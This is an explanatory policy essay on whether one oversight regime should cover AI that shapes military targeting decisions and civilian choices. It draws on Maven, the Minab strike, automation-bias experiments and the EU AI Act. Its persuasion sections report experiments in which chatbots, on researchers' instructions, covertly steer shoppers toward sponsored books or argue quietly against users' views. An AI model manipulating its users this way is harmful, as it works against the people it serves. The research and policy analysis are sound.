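# One Oversight Regime or Two for AI That Influences Military and Civilian Decisions

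## The two settings and what unified oversight could mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, rank possible targets and draft options for commanders. In civilian life, AI ranks the products, posts and answers that people see, and chatbots argue with people directly. Governments mostly oversee military and civilian uses through separate laws and bodies, where they oversee them at all. Whether that division should continue is an open question, and it has become a practical one because the same AI models are now used in both settings. An oversight regime here means a set of rules together with the bodies that test, monitor and enforce them. Unified oversight would place military and civilian uses under the same rules, the same body, or both, while separate oversight gives each setting its own rules and bodies.

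### AI influence in two cases

AI influence occurs when an AI system's output, such as a ranking, recommendation, default or argument, causes a person to decide differently than they would have without it. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad, since good advice changes decisions too.

AI software can give an officer planning artillery and missile strikes at an army headquarters a report of likely threats, an order of priority for attacking them, and a suggestion of which friendly units could best do it, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The best-known such system is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and generated plans of attack down to the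 choice of munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, in order of importance. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that Maven had over 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Other countries use AI in this way too, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* mentions China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK.

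The second case is a shopper who asks a chatbot for a book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would give. When they used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Listing sponsored books first therefore had little effect in this experiment, but the chatbot's persuasion changed the choice of roughly one shopper in three.

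The AI's influence is much easier to measure in the shopper's case than in the officer's, because the experiment has a control group. Nobody fought the same war without Maven, so outsiders have to infer from officials' remarks and leaks how far its rankings changed what commanders chose to strike.

AI influence can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is following a system's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is right. Researchers have measured both in experiments, but a stark example of algorithm aversion occurred in 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Reducing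 AI influence is therefore not in itself a safe goal for oversight.

### Decision-support systems and recommender systems

A decision-support system is software that processes data and offers options or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Early ones relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Military writers often place them in Colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", which breaks a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the first two steps, the software gathers raw intelligence and assembles it into a coherent picture. It may then rank courses of action for the person who decides.

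A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a user, usually to serve goals that the platform sets. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, class AI recommender systems as the subset of decision-support systems in which an AI algorithm recommends a course of action. Participants in their study played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided, with an AI's advice, whether to land a probe. But they classify systems by function, and a shopping chatbot has the same function, since it takes in information, narrows the options and leaves the final decision to a human.

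Military and civilian systems can also work in similar ways. Lavender, an Israeli military system, uses phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence to give each person in a database a risk score. It then ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat, according to Wood and colleagues, who rely on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Much the same description would fit a system that ranks products for customers, with a predicted chance of purchase in place of the risk score.

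Srivastava and colleagues also say that the purpose of decision-support systems is to help people make better decisions faster. A chatbot instructed to sell sponsored books serves that purpose only in part, if at all, so it may not belong in the classification even though its mechanism fits. That is a reason to favour unified rules if oversight should follow the mechanism, or to keep the settings apart if it should follow the purpose.

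### Five points of comparison

| | Targeting officer | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Who deploys the system | The armed forces, for their own staff | A company, for the public |
| Whose goals it serves | The commander's | The company's and its sponsors', and the shopper's where they coincide |
| Who makes the decision | An officer in a chain of command | The shopper alone |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly people at or near the target | Mainly the shopper |
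| Whether the person can walk away | The officer, with difficulty; people near the target, not at all | Yes, for a shopper who notices the steering |

Each row needs some qualification. On goals, Salvi and colleagues explain that a company would tilt its chatbot because large language models are costly to run, usage has grown faster than revenue, and selling placement is an obvious way to close the gap. An army has no comparable motive to mislead its own officers about targets. It does depend on contractors with their own interests, which the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* treats as a governance problem. Still, a contractor has to please the commander to get its contract renewed, whereas a shopping platform can earn money by steering its user to the wrong book.

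The two settings look more alike in who makes the final decision. The shopper chooses what to click, and the Pentagon says the officer decides what to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* makes a similar promise for a newer system that turns intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". But the person who makes the final decision can have little part in reaching it. Srivastava and colleagues observe that in AI-advised tasks the human serves mainly as a safety checkpoint, because the machine has already done the observing and orienting. That applies both to an officer with a list of targets and to a shopper who sees a handful of titles from a large catalogue.

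The settings differ most in who gets hurt. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The people who died had no part in the decision to strike. The same article summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which sources who had taken part in the US military's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Earlier sources, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people who worked from outdated information. Both accounts include the outdated information, but they differ on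 how much the software contributed to the error. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, protects civilians by limiting whom and what a force may attack and how. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, which Human Rights Watch (2026) says the US military clearly failed to do at Minab. Better targeting software could in principle spare civilians, and the Belfer Center lists fewer misidentified targets among the likely benefits. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that hasty adoption puts both troops and civilians at risk.

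The shopper's loss is much smaller, and may not be a loss at all. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. This suggests some regret, but most of those who had kept their books still wanted them. Steering people's choices of loans or medicines could harm them far more than steering their choices of novels, and there too the user would be harmed first.

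A shopper can walk away by closing the chat and using a search page, but has a reason to do so only after noticing the steering. In the group that faced open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias. Even with a prior warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. An officer can reject a given recommendation but has less freedom to refuse the tool. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* describes a leaked memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to build a new AI tool into their "workflows immediately". An anonymous source said that accompanying guidance warned against using it for targeting without human validation. The people near the target cannot opt out and probably do not know that a list exists.

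These differences stem mainly from whom each system serves and whom it harms. An army fields a targeting system to serve its user, and the system's errors mainly harm third parties, whereas a company may set a consumer system to work against its user, who then bears the harm. The usual consumer protections, such as disclosure, consent and a way to opt out, protect a user from a deployer. They would do little for a family beside a misidentified building, because the officer using the system and the army deploying it already want the same thing and can both be wrong. The law of armed conflict protects third parties by placing duties on the attacker, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot should disclose a sponsor. This asymmetry is a strong reason for separate rules but a weaker reason for separate testing, since testers in both settings may want to know how often people follow bad advice.

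### Separate rules, shared models

A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, has many uses. It is called dual-use because these include both civilian and military ones. Anthropic's Claude is part of the Maven targeting system, Defense One (2026) reported in its coverage of the Iran war. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a staff portal that already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The ChatGPT product won approval for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The chatbots that sold books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues ran on five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

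Military and civilian AI oversight are mostly separate. The European Union's AI Act, probably the most ambitious civilian law on the subject, exempts technology intended exclusively for military use under Article 2(3), according to the Belfer Center. No global agreement regulates military AI. Instead, there are non-binding frameworks and national principles, such as the five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and similar ones from the UK and India. Since 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion, but it has no formal set of principles for military AI.

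### Four meanings of "one regime"

Putting both settings under one regime could mean any of four things. The first is a single statute that covers both military targeting lists and shopping chatbots. The second is a single regulator that can investigate and penalise in both settings, however many laws it enforces. The third is a single substantive standard for when influence is wrongful, which might forbid hiding whose goals a ranking serves. Two legislatures could write that standard into separate laws for separate agencies to enforce. The fourth is a single testing body that examines AI systems and reports its findings to whoever decides on their use.

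None of these requires the others, and a person may reasonably favour some and reject the rest. Someone might want a single testing body, because a flaw in a general-purpose model can appear wherever the model is used, but oppose a single regulator, because officials who police advertising lack the clearances and training to judge an air strike. Someone else might hold that covert steering wrongs an officer and a shopper in the same way, and so want one standard but keep the existing institutions. A single statute could contain civilian and military chapters that share no rules. There are also intermediate designs, such as a common minimum standard, which would bind both settings to a short set of requirements while each keeps its own detailed rules and enforcers.

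Wood and colleagues argue that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such, even within the military, because systems fail in such different ways. A face-recognition system may be biased by people's appearance, while a system that transcribes intercepted speech may misinterpret a local dialect. If they are right, one detailed standard for all AI influence would be too blunt to be useful, but so would one for all military AI. Their argument therefore does little to support drawing the line simply between soldiers and civilians. It also barely weakens the case for a shared testing body, which could test each kind of system in its own way.

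## How AI advice changes decisions in each setting

An AI system can change a person's decision in at least six ways. It can select which options the person sees, order them, choose their wording, set a default, state how reliable its advice is, or argue with the person in conversation. All six occur in both military and consumer systems, but researchers have tested them unevenly. Most experiments with soldiers measure whether they follow advice, while most experiments with civilians measure whether their opinions or purchases change.

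### Six routes of influence

AI advice first affects a decision by selecting which options the user sees. Maven recommends some sites for attack and not others, and a social media feed shows some posts and not others. Users can reject a bad recommendation, but it is hard for them to notice a missing one. Researchers call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission when a person follows a wrong recommendation.

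The order of a list can matter because people have limited time and tend to start at the top. On its own, though, it may do little. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, listing sponsored titles first barely changed what people picked. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarises an experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts up a feed made users more hostile to the other party, and moving them down made users less hostile. A commander with hundreds of ranked targets and little time may rely on the ranking more than a reader choosing a novel does, but this is a guess.

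The order of evidence and advice matters too. In Srivastava and colleagues' Mars landing task, some participants saw the weather, satellite positions and entry angle before they judged a landing path, while others saw only the path and its risk charts. The first group made better judgments, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. In a version of the task where the AI was right only 60% of the time, they were also better at working out when it was likely to fail.

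Framing is the choice of words and labels for the same facts. A system could describe a building as a "suspected command post" or as a "building with radio traffic", and an officer might respond differently to each description. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the basic hazards of military decision-support systems. In consumer settings, the difference between a chatbot that describes a sponsored book neutrally and one that promotes it is largely framing.

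A default is what happens if the person does nothing. Most people on a social media platform see the platform's own ranking because it is the default. In a military example from 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The causes included errors in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and an established practice of leaving it on its automated settings, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

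Stated confidence is a claim about how much to trust the advice, such as a probability beside a target or a note that the software has passed extensive tests. A shopping chatbot's description of a book as a perfect match is a similar claim. Such claims help people if they are true, but false ones mislead the people who take them most seriously.

Some military software lets users argue with it in conversation, a feature more familiar from consumer chatbots. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform lets users question a recommendation in plain English and get further guidance. An officer who doubts a recommendation could therefore end up debating it with the system that produced it.

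### The aircraft experiment

The most direct comparison of future officers with civilians uses a simple task that Horowitz and Kahn designed for 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers also randomly attributed it to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, of which the last five were harder.

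People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change an answer on the AI's advice. The rate was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Much of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave people more credulous than no introduction, which would be a problem for any oversight regime that relies on brief training.

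In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The harder rounds hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could have been sure that the advice was wrong.

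The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The paper also gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two pairs differ mainly in which rounds they count. The lower rates are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, and the advice was right in roughly half of those. The higher rates cover only rounds with wrong advice, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They are therefore the better measure of how often people follow bad advice. In both pairs, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's.

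The paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which is no real difference. These figures are hard to take at face value. They too are shares of all the easier AI rounds, so if the advice was right about half the time, people were counted as rejecting about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The coding probably explains this, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a person switched to match it. Someone who started with the right answer and then got the same answer from the AI would seem to count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion, and it does not show that soldiers reject good advice far more often than they accept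 bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military training probably contributed to the cadets' lower rate of bias, but they say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52%, about what guessing would give with two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to defer to an algorithm, even if it sometimes misleads them. Adjusting for practice scores or knowledge of AI did not remove the gap in bias. West Point's selection of its students, or the small amount of course credit these cadets earned for taking part, could still explain some of it.

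The cadets also responded more to claims about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on testing is sensible because well-tested systems are usually better, but in this experiment the descriptions carried no information, since the advice was right or wrong at random under both. Training people to rely on test results helps only if the results are accurate, and a contractor that exaggerated its testing might mislead cadets more than it would mislead civilians.

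The study has other limits. Cadets are not commanders, and identifying one aircraft in a survey is very different from approving a strike. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task does not require knowledge of technology, but the gap still makes the comparison less clean. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it could not show whether cadets would notice a target missing from a list.

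It also did not test teams. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with one another before deciding. If the same happens in a headquarters, adding a second officer to check the first may help less than expected.

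### Evidence from soldiers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a newer and more realistic study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used for targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

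This is hard to reconcile with reports from the war in Gaza. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators approved suggestions from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reporting was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Either way, people may behave differently in an experiment, where they have time and know that researchers are watching, than in a unit whose superiors expect a certain number of strikes a day. An officer who follows orders to trust a system may have no cognitive bias.

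AI labels may also have no effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports on simulated battlefield scenarios run in 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot. Some used "vision AI", which detects objects on a screen and labels them, for example as a person or a vehicle. In fairly simple scenarios, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. This gives some reason to doubt both that such tools corrupt soldiers' judgment and that they improve it. The result may not hold for a staff officer who has never seen the target and has only the system's description of it.

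Soldiers, probably like most people, seem to follow AI less when the stakes are high and when they can judge for themselves, and more when someone tells them that the system is well tested. These studies therefore do not establish a single rate of automation bias for the military.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Researchers have studied argument much more closely in experiments on civilians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved ratings about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more than the unrelated chat, even though the debaters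 had picked the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. Among 275 individual human persuaders, none clearly did better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. This should worry military testers as much as consumer regulators, since an officer reading a fluent AI briefing may be no better at spotting its false claims.

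AI could change behaviour as well as stated opinions. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months. Fading matters less when a single decision is final, as with a gift or a missile strike.

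All these people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to one. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they told the chatbot to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader index of attitudes showed a small effect. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

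The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Low exposure does not fully explain the failure, since users who gave the chatbot more chances were no more persuaded. Its mentions were also brief. Users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues caution that they had told the chatbot to be restrained, that they changed only its instructions and not its training, and that participants knew they were in a study.

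Covert persuasion seems to have worked better in the book experiment, where a chatbot steered about a third of shoppers and most of them did not notice. This is probably because the shoppers had come to choose a book, so every conversation was about the decision the sponsor wanted to change, and the chatbot could spend all of it on persuasion. A targeting officer is more like these shoppers than like a user with no particular interest in basic income, because Maven's recommendations always concern the decision at hand. The weak result for covert political persuasion is therefore reassuring about elections, but much less so about shopping or targeting.

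### Changing what a feed shows

Recommender systems influence people mostly by selecting and ordering what they see, without making an argument. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) made the first direct comparison of several alternative rankings across several platforms. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some users got more posts that software rated as likely to bridge political divides, others got more of these posts and fewer toxic ones, and others got extra news from credible outlets. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

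On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is small, but it would reverse two or three years of growth in the US gap, which has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who scrolled on their phones saw the usual feed there.

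Other experiments have had mixed results. Stray and colleagues note that studies run with Meta during the 2020 election found no effect on polarization from changes such as giving people chronological feeds and showing them fewer posts from like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one for seven weeks. Moving people onto the algorithmic feed made their political opinions more conservative, but moving people off it did not shift them back, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). If that result holds up, the right to turn off a recommender may protect new users better than people it has already influenced.

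AI advice on consumer platforms has a small effect on any one user, but it matters because the platforms have so many users. Military targeting systems have relatively few users, but one mistake can kill dozens of people. A consumer regulator could therefore reasonably worry about an average shift of one point across a population. A military tester would learn little from an average and would need to find the rare cases in which a recommendation is badly wrong and somebody acts on it.

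### A worked example

Automation bias and algorithm aversion both lead to wrong decisions, and a simple formula combines them. It applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a vehicle is military or civilian:

final error = P(advice wrong) × P(followed when wrong) + P(advice right and user first wrong) × P(rejected when right)

Here, a person has "followed" the AI if their final answer matches the AI's, even if they already held that answer. The formula assumes that nobody abandons a correct answer after the AI confirms it.

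Suppose, using invented numbers, that people working alone are wrong in 20% of cases, the AI is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. When the AI is wrong, people end up agreeing with it half the time. (In 20% of these cases they had already made the same mistake, and in another 30% its advice led them to abandon a correct answer.) When the AI is right and they are initially wrong, they reject its advice 40% of the time. The AI is right and the person is initially wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, so the final error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 12.2%, well below the 20% for people working alone.

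Suppose the organisation can afford only one kind of training. It can either halve the number of people swayed by bad advice, which lowers the share who follow wrong advice from 50% to 35%, or halve the share who reject good advice, from 40% to 20%. The table compares the two options for the accurate AI and for one that is wrong 30% of the time.

| Invented example: share of final decisions that are wrong | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 30% of the time |
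|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.2% | 20.6% |
| Training against automation bias | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Training against algorithm aversion | 8.6% | 17.8% |

It is better to teach users of the accurate AI to accept good advice, and users of the poor one to resist bad advice. Without any training, users of the poor AI would do slightly better to switch it off. A single rule such as "warn users not to over-rely on AI" could therefore reduce errors in one place and increase them in another. The rule's effect depends on the quality of the system and the skill of its users, not on whether they are military or civilian.

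In practice, the formula's inputs would change as the AI improved. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A better AI may therefore lower the first term of the formula by less than its accuracy would suggest. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but mistaking a school for a barracks is far worse than the opposite mistake. A tester would have to weight errors by severity, and armies and consumer regulators would surely choose different weights.

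Many consumer decisions do not fit the formula because they have no correct answer. A shopper who picks a sponsored novel has not made an error in the way that a cadet who misidentifies an aircraft has. For such choices, researchers can measure how far AI moved people from what they would otherwise have chosen, but they need another standard to judge whether that influence was wrongful.

### What the evidence gives each side

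The case for shared research and testing is strong. The same six routes appear in both settings, and experiments designed for one can often serve the other. The aircraft task worked unchanged on cadets and the general public, and the order in which people see evidence and advice matters in a Mars landing exercise that belongs to neither setting. General-purpose models strengthen the case. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of Claude to raise donations, and Claude is also part of Maven. If a model is good at producing convincing false claims, both military and civilian customers need to know, and it makes little sense for two teams to discover this separately.

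Supporters of separate oversight can reply that a shared test need not lead to shared safeguards. An army can choose who uses a system, train them for months, and forbid them to use it until they pass, whereas a shopping platform can't select or train its customers this way. If the cadets' advantage comes from training, then training is a serious safeguard in the military but a weak one for consumers, who would benefit more from limits on what the chatbot may do. The settings also differ in how easily outsiders can audit a system. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could catch covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time, which is feasible for a public product but harder for a classified one.

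This argument is plausible, but the experiments support it less firmly than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with members of the public on the same military task, so the difference between 8.3% and 18.2% is between groups of people, not between military and civilian decisions. Horowitz and Kahn proposed adding a non-military scenario to future studies so that researchers could compare the two kinds of decision directly. An experiment that gave both kinds to the same officers and civilians would do more to settle the question than another study of either group alone, and a body with access to both groups could run it most easily.

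## Where the law divides military from civilian AI

Whether a safeguard reduces errors may depend more on the AI system and its users than on whether they are military, yet most AI laws exempt military uses. The clause that exempts a class of uses from a law is called a scope exclusion. It sets no rules for the uses it exempts, which may fall under stricter law, looser law or none. Judging an exclusion therefore requires checking what other law applies to those uses.

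### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is essentially a product-safety law. It puts duties on companies that supply AI systems (providers) and organisations that use them (deployers), and the duties grow with the risk of the use. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries.

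The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrower than it looks. *The Drone in the Room* (sUAS News, 2026), a trade-press article, warns makers of counter-drone equipment not to rely on the exclusion, because they sell the same radio detectors and cameras to airbases, stadiums and prisons. Once a product is also on the market for civilian purposes, its maker can no longer count on being excluded. The phrase "in so far", however, allows an army's use of a product to stay outside the Act even when the Act covers the product itself.

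The EU AI Act's exclusion names military, defence and national security purposes separately. The first two are hard to tell apart. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) noted while the Act was still a draft that the EU treaties put an "or" between military implications and defence, which suggests that they can differ. The difference seems to matter little, since the Act excludes both for the same reasons. National security is easier to distinguish because it includes peacetime work inside a country, such as watching suspected terrorists, and need not involve soldiers.

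A system's purpose can also change, and the Act deals with this mainly in Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. The organisation that puts it to the new use must then make sure it complies. A system marketed for both military and civilian purposes is under the Act from the start, but the Act does not apply to an army's use of it, or to an army's use of a purely civilian product, modified or not.

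The Act covers military software that is put to civilian use, but not an army's use of civilian software. This is reasonable for a law about the civilian market, but it means an army can buy a product that passed civilian checks for one purpose and use it for a far more dangerous one, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check that second use.

### One product, three buyers

Suppose a company sells software that merges records from many sources to score and rank people. A retailer uses it to decide which customers get special offers, a border police force to decide which travellers to question, and an army to pick out possible threats, much as Israel does with its Lavender system.

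The retailer has few duties under the AI Act. The Act's heaviest requirements apply only to listed "high-risk" uses. Choosing customers for offers is not on the list, although using the same software to choose job applicants would be. The Act's ban on certain manipulative practices still applies, and so does EU data protection law, because the software processes personal data.

The border police are in a very different position. The Act's list includes systems that assess whether people entering the EU pose a security or migration risk. The company must therefore manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, design it so that humans can oversee it, and assess its conformity before selling it. The police must assign trained people to supervise it and assess its effects on fundamental rights. They also get some exceptions, such as registering the system in a part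 of the EU database that the public cannot see. (The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.)

The AI Act does not apply if the army has its own version of the software and the company sells that version only for military use. The law of armed conflict governs any attack the army makes using the software.

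| Buyer and use | Does the AI Act apply? | Other main law |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer ranks customers for offers | Yes, with few duties | Data protection and consumer law |
| Border police rank travellers for questioning | Yes, with high-risk duties | Data protection and human rights law |
| Army ranks possible threats with its own version | No | International humanitarian law and human rights law |
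| Border police borrow the army's version | Yes, from the first such use | Data protection and human rights law |

Suppose the army lends its version to the border police for a summer. The software is the same, but its use is now high-risk under the Act, and the recital makes the police responsible for compliance. Article 25 treats whoever gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider, so the police also seem to take on all of a provider's duties. They are badly placed to carry these out, because they did not build the system and may be unable to find out what data its developers used if the army has classified it.

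Critics of the exclusion focus on the point at which a military system moves into civilian use. In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that a check at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected data or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX told Besliu that systems trained on classified or skewed military data may fail civilian standards. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify pointed out that the Act applies to even a brief civilian use. They can all be right, because the Act has no gap here on paper, but a duty to comply is less effective when the organisation that bears it lacks the necessary records.

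It is harder to say how often armies hand AI systems to police. Ajanovic describes constant demand for it and says authorities routinely use surveillance tools built to find terrorists against street activists. The cases named in Besliu's article are less clear. The Spanish company Indra markets its IndraMind system for both defence and civil infrastructure, which would put it under the Act from the start. The German company Hensoldt says nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Besliu's most concrete example is of civilian tools put to military use. An Israeli military intelligence unit used commercial face recognition from Corsight, alongside Google Photos, to help identify possible targets, and the recital would leave a European army free to do the same.

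Suppliers may reduce the problem for commercial reasons. One version that complies with the AI Act could serve every customer, since the recital lets an army use a compliant product too. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), argues that a company serving both police and security agencies will have to develop two kinds of system, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, and she herself doubts that a separate version built to avoid the Act would be profitable. If she is right about profit, many armies will end up with software that met civilian requirements, but for uses other than their own.

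### The reasons for the exclusion

EU legislators gave two main reasons in Recital 24 for excluding military AI from the AI Act. The first is that they lack the power to regulate it. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty. The second is that public international law, which binds states in their dealings with one another, is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military activities.

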